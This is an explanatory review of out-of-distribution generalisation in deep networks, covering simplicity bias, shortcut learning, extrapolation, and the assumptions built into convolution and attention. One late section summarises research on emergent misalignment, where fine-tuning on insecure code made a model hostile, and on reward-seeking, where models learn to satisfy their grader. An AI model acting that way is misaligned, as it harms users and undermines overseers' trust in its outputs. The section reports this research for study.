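# Why deep networks generalise beyond their training distribution: inductive biases, hierarchical composition and the role of depth

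## What does it mean to generalise beyond the training distribution?

Generalisation in machine learning is the ability of a trained model to give correct answers on inputs that were absent from its training data. In the 1980s, learning theorists worked out when a model should generalise to new inputs from the same source as its training data. Their theorems do not cover inputs from a different source, on which deep neural networks often do well but sometimes fail badly.

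### Layers, weights and representations

A neural network takes an input written as a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and applies a series of layers to it, each working on the output of the one before. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, define the standard feedforward network by starting from $x^{(0)} = x$ and computing, for each layer $t$ in turn,

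$$x^{(t)} = \sigma\left(W^{(t)} x^{(t-1)} + b^{(t)}\right).$$

Here $W^{(t)}$ is a matrix of weights, $b^{(t)}$ is a vector of offsets, and $\sigma$ replaces every negative number with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The last layer leaves out $\sigma$. If the other layers left it out too, the network would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus an offset, however many layers it had. These networks are also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs.

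A network's depth is the number of layers it applies in sequence. A layer's width is its number of units, which is also the length of the activation vector it produces. This vector is the layer's representation of the input. Many modern networks use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that $x^{(t)} = x^{(t-1)} + F(x^{(t-1)})$. The layer then only has to compute a correction, and when $F$ is close to zero the input passes through almost unchanged.

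To find out what a representation contains, researchers often use a linear probe: they freeze the network, collect one layer's representations of many inputs, and train a linear classifier on them. A probe that recovers, say, the shape of an object shows that the information is there in an easily readable form. (It does not show that the later layers use it.)

A network's weights start at random values. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The procedure uses no inputs from outside the training set.

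### Why ordinary test accuracy is not enough

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples come from. Developers normally hold back some examples from that same distribution and report accuracy on them. This is in-distribution accuracy, and it has solid theory behind it. Suppose a learner picks a rule from a finite list $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the true one, and its choice fits $n$ independent training examples perfectly. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule's error rate on new examples is at most

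$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidate rules and 10,000 examples, the bound on the error is about 0.2% at 99% confidence, because a bad rule would have to get all 10,000 examples right by luck. A longer list of candidates raises the bound only slightly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that a list a million times longer adds only about 20 bits to the first term.

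All of this assumes that the training examples come from the distribution on which the rule is later tested. Test inputs from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the guarantee no longer applies to them. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) show when more training examples can restore it. If, for example, every event with a substantial probability at test time had at least a tenth of that probability in training, roughly ten times as many examples are enough (slightly more, because of a logarithm). But if a substantial share of the test inputs had no chance of appearing in training, no number of examples is enough. This is usually true in the cases people care about.

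### Four kinds of shift

The term "out-of-distribution" doesn't specify how test data differ from training data, and researchers classify the cases it covers in various ways. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language, found six main types of generalisation in that field alone. Four kinds of distribution shift are enough to organise most of the evidence on deep networks.

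The most familiar case is a new style or domain, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives sketches, or a model trained on one hospital's scans receives another's. WILDS, a widely used benchmark of real-world shifts, covers medical images, satellite images and text. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) draws on a distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift. In a diversity shift, the test data come from a region that the training data never covered, but the process that generates the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, an accidental regularity in the training data changes or reverses. Correlation shift causes failures in models that rely on shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training distribution only because of such a regularity.

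Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of known parts correctly. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) gives a minimal case with two factors. The training data centre on the settings $(0,0)$, $(a,0)$ and $(0,a)$, so each factor appears switched on by itself, and the test setting is $(a,a)$. Compositional generalisation is appealing because, with 20 such factors, about 20 training settings would cover the parts of more than a million possible combinations.

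A model can also face problems that are longer or more deeply nested than those it was trained on. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) defines length generalisation as the ability to generalise from shorter to longer inputs. Yang and colleagues trained a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step, using worked solutions of up to 595 tokens. It answered 99.6% of new problems correctly when their solutions were in the upper half of that range, but only 14.2% when their solutions were one and a half to two times the limit. Each answer was a single digit, so a random guess would be right about 10% of the time.

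The last kind is values outside the training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks continue in almost straight lines outside the training data along any direction from the origin. They proved this for two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width and observed it at other depths and widths. For example, a network that has learned $x^2$ between −1 and 4 and continues with the slope it reached at 4, which is 8, returns 64 at $x = 10$ instead of 100. Linear targets don't cause this error, provided the training data cover every direction. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that the theorem concerns ReLU and does not automatically carry over to smoother activation functions. A network they built with one of these, GELU, diverged on both sides of the data, although the shape of a single GELU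 unit suggests that it would flatten out on one side.

These kinds overlap. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) notes that new combinations and longer inputs both put test data where the training distribution has zero probability, which is where the extended guarantee no longer holds. A correlation shift can also be caused by a missing combination. For example, if a photo collection shows camels only in deserts (an example from Xu and colleagues), it lacks camels on grass.

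### Red squares and blue circles

A toy example isolates the difficulty. A classifier learns from red squares, which carry the label A, and blue circles, which carry the label B. Then it receives a blue square. There are two inputs it has never met (the other is a red circle) and so four ways to complete the pattern:

| Rule | Red square (training) | Blue circle (training) | Blue square (new) | Red circle (new) |
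|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by colour | A | B | B | A |
| Sort by shape | A | B | A | B |
| A only if red and square | A | B | B | B |
| A if red or square | A | B | A | A |

All four rules fit the training data perfectly. They also score 100% on any held-out test set from the same distribution, so we can't distinguish them by ordinary test accuracy. Adding a million more red squares and blue circles wouldn't help. One labelled blue square would rule out two of the four rules, but it is a new kind of example that someone would have to think of collecting.

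Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which rule networks learn when several fit the training data equally well. In their training images of simple objects, colour, shape, scale and orientation all varied together, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. On test images where these features no longer matched, a feedforward network, a 20-layer residual network and a vision transformer all classified by colour, with accuracy near 100% when colour defined the right answer. The result was stable across ten random initialisations, so in this setting the choice between equally good rules was far from random.

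In other settings, how an agent generalises depends partly on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the random seed between runs, and then offered each agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Most chose the gem. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so different agents had probably learned to detect the goal through different colour channels. Asking whether they had learned colour or shape was therefore partly the wrong question, because they had learned something narrower than either. Their performance on the training task would not have revealed this.

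This situation is called underspecification, and it is not limited to toy mazes. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, describes models that have similar validation accuracy but behave substantially differently out of distribution. These differences often appear between models trained with different random seeds.

### No free lunch, and what decides instead

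The table also shows a small case of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert proved in its general form in 1996. If all four rules are equally likely to be the true one, a learner will be right on one of the two new inputs on average, whatever it guesses. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that every learner has the same average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples over all binary classification problems. No learner can therefore beat guessing without some assumption about which problems are likely.

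The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all problems, giving equal weight to every possible labelling, and almost all of those are noise. For example, at most one in 512 bit strings of a given length has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Labels in real data sets are much more regular. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several standard image and tabular data sets far below the size that random labels would need. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning on real problems, but it does mean that any success comes from a match between the learner's assumptions and the world's regularities.

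Those assumptions are the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to learn one rule rather than another when both fit the training data. The architecture, the starting weights, the training algorithm and (as the maze agents show) the input encoding all contribute to it.

Aaronson and colleagues explain why preferring the simplest rule, known as simplicity bias, doesn't fully settle how a learner should generalise. Imagine a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. One rule is "say cat for cats". Another is "say cat for cats if the pixel is red, and swap the answers if it is yellow". Both fit the training photos, and a network can represent either about equally easily, but they give opposite answers on a photo with a yellow pixel. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle in 1946 with the invented colour "grue",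 which means green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue. "Green" looks simpler only to people who have a word for it; in a language built on "grue" and its partner "bleen", "green" needs the more complicated definition. For a network, the architecture and the encoding of the input determine which rules are simple, as language does in Goodman's example.

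An inductive bias can be hard, ruling out some functions entirely, or soft, allowing every function but penalising some more than others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives convolution as the standard example of a hard bias. A convolutional network is an MLP with most of its weights removed and the rest forced to share values, so it must treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image. Wilson's running example of a soft bias is a high-degree polynomial $\sum_j w_j x^j$, fitted with a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $\gamma > 1$, so that higher powers are penalised more heavily. The fit is a straight line if the data lie on one, and uses higher powers as needed if the data curve. In three test problems with varying amounts of data, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did as well as or better than both an unpenalised one of degree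 15 and one of degree 2. Wilson concludes that forbidding functions is unnecessary and arguably undesirable.

That conclusion looks right for in-distribution accuracy, which is what the polynomial tests and Wilson's theorems measure, but it is less certain out of distribution. In the arithmetic experiment, Yang and colleagues also trained a second version of the same transformer on the same problems with a hard bias, hiding everything outside the subproblem it was working on. Within the training lengths, this version had no large advantage once there was enough data. On problems one and a half to two times the maximum training length, it scored 99.6%, against 14.2% for the unrestricted version. The unrestricted architecture had enough capacity, since they prove that a transformer reading everything can imitate the restricted one with a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor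 more parameters. It could have represented the right rule, but training found another that fitted equally well. The restriction helped because its designers already knew which parts of the text were irrelevant, and often nobody knows this. Its benefit also had limits, as accuracy fell to 76.4% beyond five times the training length.

### Three claims about depth

The claim that deeper networks generalise better can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence. The first, about expressivity, is that a deep network of moderate size can compute functions that a shallow one could match only with enormous width. The second, about learning, is that gradient descent finds such a function in a deep network from a reasonable number of examples. The number needed for a given accuracy is called the sample complexity. The third, about transfer, is that the function it finds stays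 correct when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

A deep network that can express a function will not necessarily learn it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied fractal patterns that deep networks can express exactly with few parameters and shallow ones cannot. They proved that when the examples concentrate on the finest details of such a pattern, gradient-based training is likely to fail, even in a network deep enough to represent it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, accordingly treats expressive capacity, optimisation and generalisation as separate questions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that deep MLPs are biased towards building complicated functions out of simpler ones, which would help with learning wherever the world has that structure. But *Deep learning* (2021), a review from the same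 year, noted that none of the results it covered made a case that greater depth helps optimisation or generalisation.

The second also does not guarantee the third. The two arithmetic models above both had six layers and learned the task, but only one still worked on inputs much longer than those in training. Extra depth can even hurt extrapolation. Xu and colleagues trained networks whose activation function squares its input to learn a quadratic function. Two-layer networks extrapolated well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers, which can match the quadratic on the training data and diverge from it elsewhere.

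## Which rule does a network learn when several fit its training data?

Four rules fit the red squares and blue circles equally well, and real training sets allow far more. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small numerical example. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers in the same range. About 288 quintillion such functions return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. One is $f(x) = x$, which most people would guess and which returns 0 for 0. Another returns the remainder when $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ is divided by 19. It fits just as well, because the product is zero at all three points, but it returns 9 for 0.

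The usual advice to choose from a small family of functions doesn't settle the choice between the straight line and the second function, because each belongs to a family of 361 here. The straight line's family contains all the straight lines, and the other is made by fixing the second function's two leading terms and varying the rest. A preference for the straight line must therefore come from something other than family size. In neural networks, part of that preference exists before training starts.

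### Random weights tend to give simple functions

If a computer runs programs whose bits are chosen by coin flips, a particular program of $K$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-K}$. An output that needs a 10-bit program therefore appears about once in a thousand tries, and one that needs 100 bits almost never appears. An output's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A neural network's weights play a similar role to the program, although the network is not a general-purpose computer. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

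Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this directly. They drew a network's weights at random, recorded which function resulted, and repeated this many times. The share of draws that give a function $f$ is its prior probability $P(f)$, and it obeyed a bound of the form

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

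where $K(f)$ is an estimate of the function's description length and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. Each extra bit of description lowers the ceiling on the probability by a factor of $2^a$. It is only a ceiling, so a function with a short description can still be rare.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues used this method in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) to test whether the bias explains generalisation. They studied functions that take seven binary digits and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 labels fully describes each function, and there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Their network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to represent all of these functions. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so they used a Lempel-Ziv measure, which works like file compression and gives a low score to strings that repeat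 earlier patterns.

Researchers drew a network's weights at random 100 million times, and the simplest functions came up again and again. If all functions were equally likely, practically every draw would have given a different function, and nearly all of them would have looked like noise.

But there are far more complex functions than simple ones, and this matters as much as the probability of each one. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If the bias is slightly weaker, with $P(f) \propto 2^{-\alpha K}$ and $\alpha < 1$, the total probability at complexity $K$ grows as $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, the functions at one level of complexity are together about a thousand times more likely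 than those 100 bits simpler.

Earlier work had shown that networks have this bias and that they generalise, but it could not easily change the bias to see whether generalisation changed too. Mingard and colleagues found a way by using the tanh activation function, which squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. When $\sigma_w$ is small, the network is in an ordered regime, in which similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. When it is large, the network is chaotic: small differences between inputs grow at each layer, so neighbouring inputs can receive unrelated labels. (ReLU networks don't allow this experiment, as their prior barely changes with $\sigma_w$.)

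At $\sigma_w = 1$ the two factors nearly cancelled, and the prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network. At $\sigma_w = 8$, random networks mostly produced complex functions, even though the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function. A strong bias towards simplicity can therefore be too weak to make random networks mostly simple, because complex functions outnumber simple ones by an even larger factor.

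### How well the prior predicts trained networks

Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit such a training set, and choosing one uniformly at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. For simple targets, the $\sigma_w = 1$ network generalised much better than the $\sigma_w = 8$ network. Over 1,000 random starts, the $\sigma_w = 1$ network typically found a function simpler than the target, while the other found one more complex. When the target was very complex, both generalised badly.

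The prior also predicts the results of training in more detail. Suppose a function is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. It then fits $n$ random training examples with probability of about $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for instance, fits 64 examples only about once in 850 tries. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, which gives the probability of ending up at complexity $K$:

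$$P(K \mid \text{data}) \propto P(K)\,\big\langle(1-\varepsilon(K))^n\big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the five most accurate functions of that complexity. The first factor depends only on the network and the second only on the data. Although the formula leaves out gradient descent, its predicted distributions matched the main pattern in the trained networks for three targets, several training set sizes and both values of $\sigma_w$. In this small system, training behaved roughly like drawing random sets of weights until one fit the training data. The formula predicts only how complex the learned function will be, and very different functions can be equally complex.

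Another experiment bears on Wilson's case for soft inductive biases over hard ones. Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a hard complexity limit. A learner that chose at random among the rest did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error rose steadily as they raised the limit. The error of the $\sigma_w = 1$ network hardly changed. The network could represent the complex functions but rarely learned them, so nobody needed to know the target's complexity in advance.

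There is a theorem for this case too. A soft preference $P(f)$, fixed before the data arrive, replaces the term $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ in the bound for a finite list of rules with one that depends on the function the learner actually chose:

$$\frac{\ln(1/P(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $P(f) = 2^{-K(f)}$, a rule with a 1,000-bit description that fits 10,000 examples has an error rate of at most about 7%, at 99% confidence. This bound does not depend on how many more complex rules the network could have represented, which is why a network with far more weights than training examples can still generalise. Like the original bound, it covers only test data from the training distribution.

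Evidence from real images is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Increasing $\sigma_w$ or adding layers raised the test error, since both push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. Greater depth therefore weakened the simplicity bias in these networks. These systems are too big for the full calculation, so the argument depends on their resemblance to the small system.

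### Low frequencies come first

A second kind of simplicity bias appears during training. In a curve written as a sum of waves, the low frequencies give the broad shape and the high frequencies give the fine detail. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network on a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. The network fitted the lowest frequencies first, even when the higher ones had larger amplitudes.

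The reason is easiest to see in very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with their weights during training. The error then splits into independent components, and the component at frequency $k$ shrinks as

$$e_k(t) = e_k(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_k t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_k$ is a number set by the architecture and the inputs. For standard networks, $\lambda_k$ gets smaller as the frequency rises. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the rates for two-layer ReLU networks. With one-dimensional inputs, the time needed to learn a frequency grows as its square, so a wave ten times faster takes about a hundred times as long.

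Learning low frequencies first helps with noisy labels, because random errors vary sharply from one example to the next and the network fits them late. It also makes the learned function smooth between training points. However, a rule with a short description can still be a high-frequency function. "Answer 1 if an odd number of the digits are 1" is a very short rule, but its answer flips whenever a single digit changes, and it is notoriously hard to learn by gradient descent. So "networks prefer simple rules" can mean that they prefer low-frequency functions or that they prefer rules with short descriptions, and in a case like this the two meanings conflict.

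The encoding of the input also changes which functions count as smooth. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to return the colour of a picture at given pixel coordinates. The networks produced a blurry picture from the raw coordinates, but reproduced the fine detail when given sines and cosines of the coordinates instead.

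### What the simplicity bias leaves unexplained

Ebtekar and colleagues raise the objection that a claim about simplicity could be empty, since any preference counts as simplicity in some language, as with "green" and "grue". The measure of simplicity must therefore be chosen independently of the network. Mingard and colleagues used such a measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity, and other standard measures gave similar results. It is then an empirical fact, which could have been otherwise, that ordinary networks favour the same kind of regularity that many real data sets contain.

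The bias depends on the activation function and the starting weights, as the chaotic tanh networks show, though Mingard and colleagues call the $\sigma_w = 8$ network artefactual. The bias is therefore a property of the settings that people normally use rather than of neural networks in general.

Whether the influence of a network's starting weights survives training depends on how the network is trained. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained nine-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every network fitted at least 99.5% of its training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this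 gap almost unchanged. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points. It disappeared under a standard, well-tuned recipe with a higher learning rate, data augmentation and weight decay (a steady pull on all weights towards zero). That recipe also gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

For example, suppose a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, predicts $y$ as $abx$, and training minimises $(abx - y)^2$. If the steps are infinitely small, gradient descent changes $a^2$ and $b^2$ at the same rate, so $a^2 - b^2$ keeps its starting value throughout training. Many pairs of weights fit the data, and the starting point determines which pair the network reaches. Weight decay makes the difference $a^2 - b^2$ shrink exponentially. Larger steps, noise from small batches and adaptive optimisers also change it, at different speeds.

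Das and colleagues conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the random network. Their experiment does not fully support this. Their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the activations and largely cancels the effect of the overall size of the preceding weights. Larger starting weights therefore probably had little effect on which functions a random network would compute, and mainly made each training step smaller relative to the weights. The study does show that standard training can erase the effect of the initial scale, but the architecture stayed the same throughout, so any preference that comes from how it turns weights into functions could remain.

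None of this gives depth a special role. The learning times for different frequencies were calculated for two-layer networks. Mingard and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gaussian processes, the mathematical limit of infinitely wide networks. They say their question applies to all high-capacity models and is separate from how to improve a model that already generalises. Simplicity bias is a good candidate for explaining why a network with millions of spare weights generalises at all. It doesn't explain why a deep network should do better than a wide shallow one, and nearly all of the evidence for it comes from in-distribution tests.

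### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

The same bias can do harm out of distribution. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made images in which the shape and texture belong to different objects, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They showed the images to people and to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network.

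Classifying by texture works well on ordinary photographs. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that processes patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and adds up the evidence from them, ignoring their positions. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 87.6% of the test images. A classifier can do well on ImageNet without putting together the outline of an object, so training on those images does little to favour a rule that uses outlines.

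Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the architecture can learn shape. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the outlines but made texture useless for telling the classes apart. ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs put the right class in its top five for only about 16% of the repainted images. When trained on repainted images, it did so for 79%, and it chose shape 81% of the time on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. Texture bias therefore comes from the network and its data together. The images with conflicting cues have no objectively correct label, but people still recognise most of the objects in the repainted photographs, so the low score on those is a real failure.

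It is hard to say how much simpler one cue in a natural photograph is than another. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, controlled the difference by joining two pictures into one. The upper half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the lower half was a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, 0 always came with a car and 1 with a truck, so either half alone was enough to predict the label. The networks classified new pictures of this kind almost perfectly. Randomising the digits in the test pictures reduced performance to chance, while randomising the vehicles barely changed it. The networks relied on the digit and had learned almost nothing about the vehicle, although the same architectures can tell cars from trucks when that is the only cue.

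A network often does not use both cues, even though a second one would make its answers more reliable. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) explains that the cue a network learns fastest reduces the training signal for learning the others. Under the usual loss for classification, the size of the training signal from an example is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network already gives to the correct answer. With two classes, $p$ starts near 0.5. Once the digit alone brings it to 0.99, only about a fiftieth of the original signal remains for learning about trucks.

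Shah and colleagues also found that networks can stick with the simpler feature even when a more complex one predicts the label more reliably. Simplicity bias then hurts even in-distribution accuracy. A related pattern appears in agents that learn by trial and error. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and identified salient features as a driver of their behaviour there.

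These experiments explain why the networks in Scimeca and colleagues' coloured-shapes experiment could so consistently learn the same wrong rule. A shared bias makes the choice of rule predictable even when the rule is wrong. The simplest rule that fits the training data is a good guess only if the data rule out simpler rules that are wrong.

### Far from the data, predictions often become constant

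A shortcut fails when its cue is still present in the input but is no longer informative. Networks fail in a different way when little in the input looks familiar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied eight data sets with shifts such as increasingly corrupted images, using convolutional networks and transformers. As the inputs moved further from the training data, the predictions often moved towards a constant value.

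That value is usually the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a network trained to predict a number using squared error, it is the average training label. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so if half of the training images were dogs, the predicted probability of "dog" drifts towards 50%.

Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the representations. Training adjusts a layer's weights $W$ to respond strongly to patterns in the training data, and an unfamiliar input tends to give the layer a smaller representation $h$ that lines up less well with those weights. $Wh$ then shrinks, so most of the output comes from the offset $b$, which is the same for every input. This is consistent with the straight-line extrapolation of ReLU networks, which concerns inputs that grow without limit in one direction, because the representations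 of those inputs grow too.

Reverting to a constant can be useful. Kang and colleagues designed a system that can either classify an input or abstain, and chose the rewards so that the best constant answer was to abstain. The system then abstained more often on unfamiliar inputs, even though it had seen none during training. But this depends on the input looking unfamiliar to the network. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, a picture with a clear digit and the wrong vehicle still produces a strong response to the digit, so nothing pushes the network's output towards a constant. Its answer will probably be confident and wrong.

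### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Several rules of behaviour can also fit the data used to fine-tune a language model. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of unrelated questions. This did not happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class.

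The narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broad rule "be malicious" both fit training data made up of insecure code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, tested whether a model learns the narrow or the broad kind of rule more easily when trained on bad medical advice. They had to penalise changes to the model's other answers to get one that gave bad advice only on medicine. The broad solution fitted the data better for a weight change of the same size, and the narrow model drifted towards it when they removed the penalty.

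Reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely, can also spread traits that nobody rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express the change in a trait's average level as

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

where $s$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The trait spreads if it merely tends to occur in answers that earn reward.

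Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from several AI companies and research groups, introduces a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such trait is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and doing it. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This is plausibly because training reinforces a strategy that works across environments in all of them, but reinforces a trick for one environment only when that environment comes up.

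The evidence from real language models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with what they had learned their grader favoured. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

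## What do convolution and self-attention assume about the data, and when does that help?

Simplicity bias appears even in plain fully connected networks, whose design contains no information about images, text or molecules. Most networks in use also have more specific assumptions built into their layers. An assumption that holds for both the training and test data can exclude wrong rules that fit the training data. An assumption can also be false, or become unnecessary once there is enough data.

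### Convolution

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of its input and applies the same weights at every position. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, write out a tiny case, an image two pixels high and three wide with a filter of two by two. The filter fits in two places, so the layer multiplies the six pixel values by

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b & 0 & c & d & 0 \\ 0 & a & b & 0 & c & d \end{pmatrix}.$$

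A fully connected layer would have twelve independent weights here. Convolution sets four of them to zero, because each output depends only on nearby pixels (locality), and fills the other eight with copies of four numbers (weight sharing).

The saving is much larger for real images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of size 3 by 3 needs 27 weights per filter, nine for each colour channel, or 1,728 in total. If the layer pads the edges of the image, it produces 64 numbers at each of 1,024 positions, or 65,536 outputs in total. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need 3,072 × 65,536 weights, or about 201 million.

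Weight sharing also makes the layer equivariant to shifts, meaning that the output moves with the input, or $f(Ux) = Uf(x)$ for a shift $U$. Averaging the final outputs over all positions then makes the answer independent of the object's position. A network like this trained only on photos with cats on the left will also recognise cats on the right, even though those photos are out of distribution. The guarantee is only approximate in practice because many networks pad the edges with zeros, which let the network detect how close a pixel is to the border, and many skip positions to shrink the image.

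If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same fixed way, a fully connected network would learn just as well as before, because its architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network would do much worse.

Because each convolution covers only a small area, a convolutional network needs many layers to relate distant parts of an image. With 3 by 3 filters, an output depends on a region three pixels wide after one layer, five after two and 17 after eight. The texture bias of ResNet-50 shows that a network may still rely on local detail even when its outputs can draw on a large region.

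### Self-attention

Self-attention, the main component of transformers, has no fixed window. It takes a list of $n$ vectors, called tokens, which might stand for words or pieces of an image. With the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$, the layer computes queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, and then

$$\text{Attention}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

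where $d$ is the length of each query and key. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each token's query matches every token's key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so each output is a weighted average of all the values. Convolution always combines the same neighbours, whereas attention selects tokens by their content. A pronoun, for instance, can draw information from a name three words earlier or three hundred.

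The three weight matrices don't depend on $n$, so the same layer can process a list of any length. It also ignores order. If the words of "dog bites man" change places, the outputs change places in the same way and are otherwise identical. Transformers therefore need information about position, which designers usually add to the tokens or to the scores. (Language models that let each word attend only to earlier ones get some information about order from that restriction.)

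*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them as words. Its position vectors initially contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data which patches are next to each other. A larger image produces more patches than the model has position vectors for, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolated between the learned vectors and then fine-tuned the model.

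A model that can process a longer input may still process it incorrectly. If the one relevant token scores 5 points higher than each of the others, it gets 94% of the attention weight in a list of 10 tokens but only 13% in a list of 1,000. A rule that worked on short lists can therefore fail on long ones, even though the model's parameters are the same.

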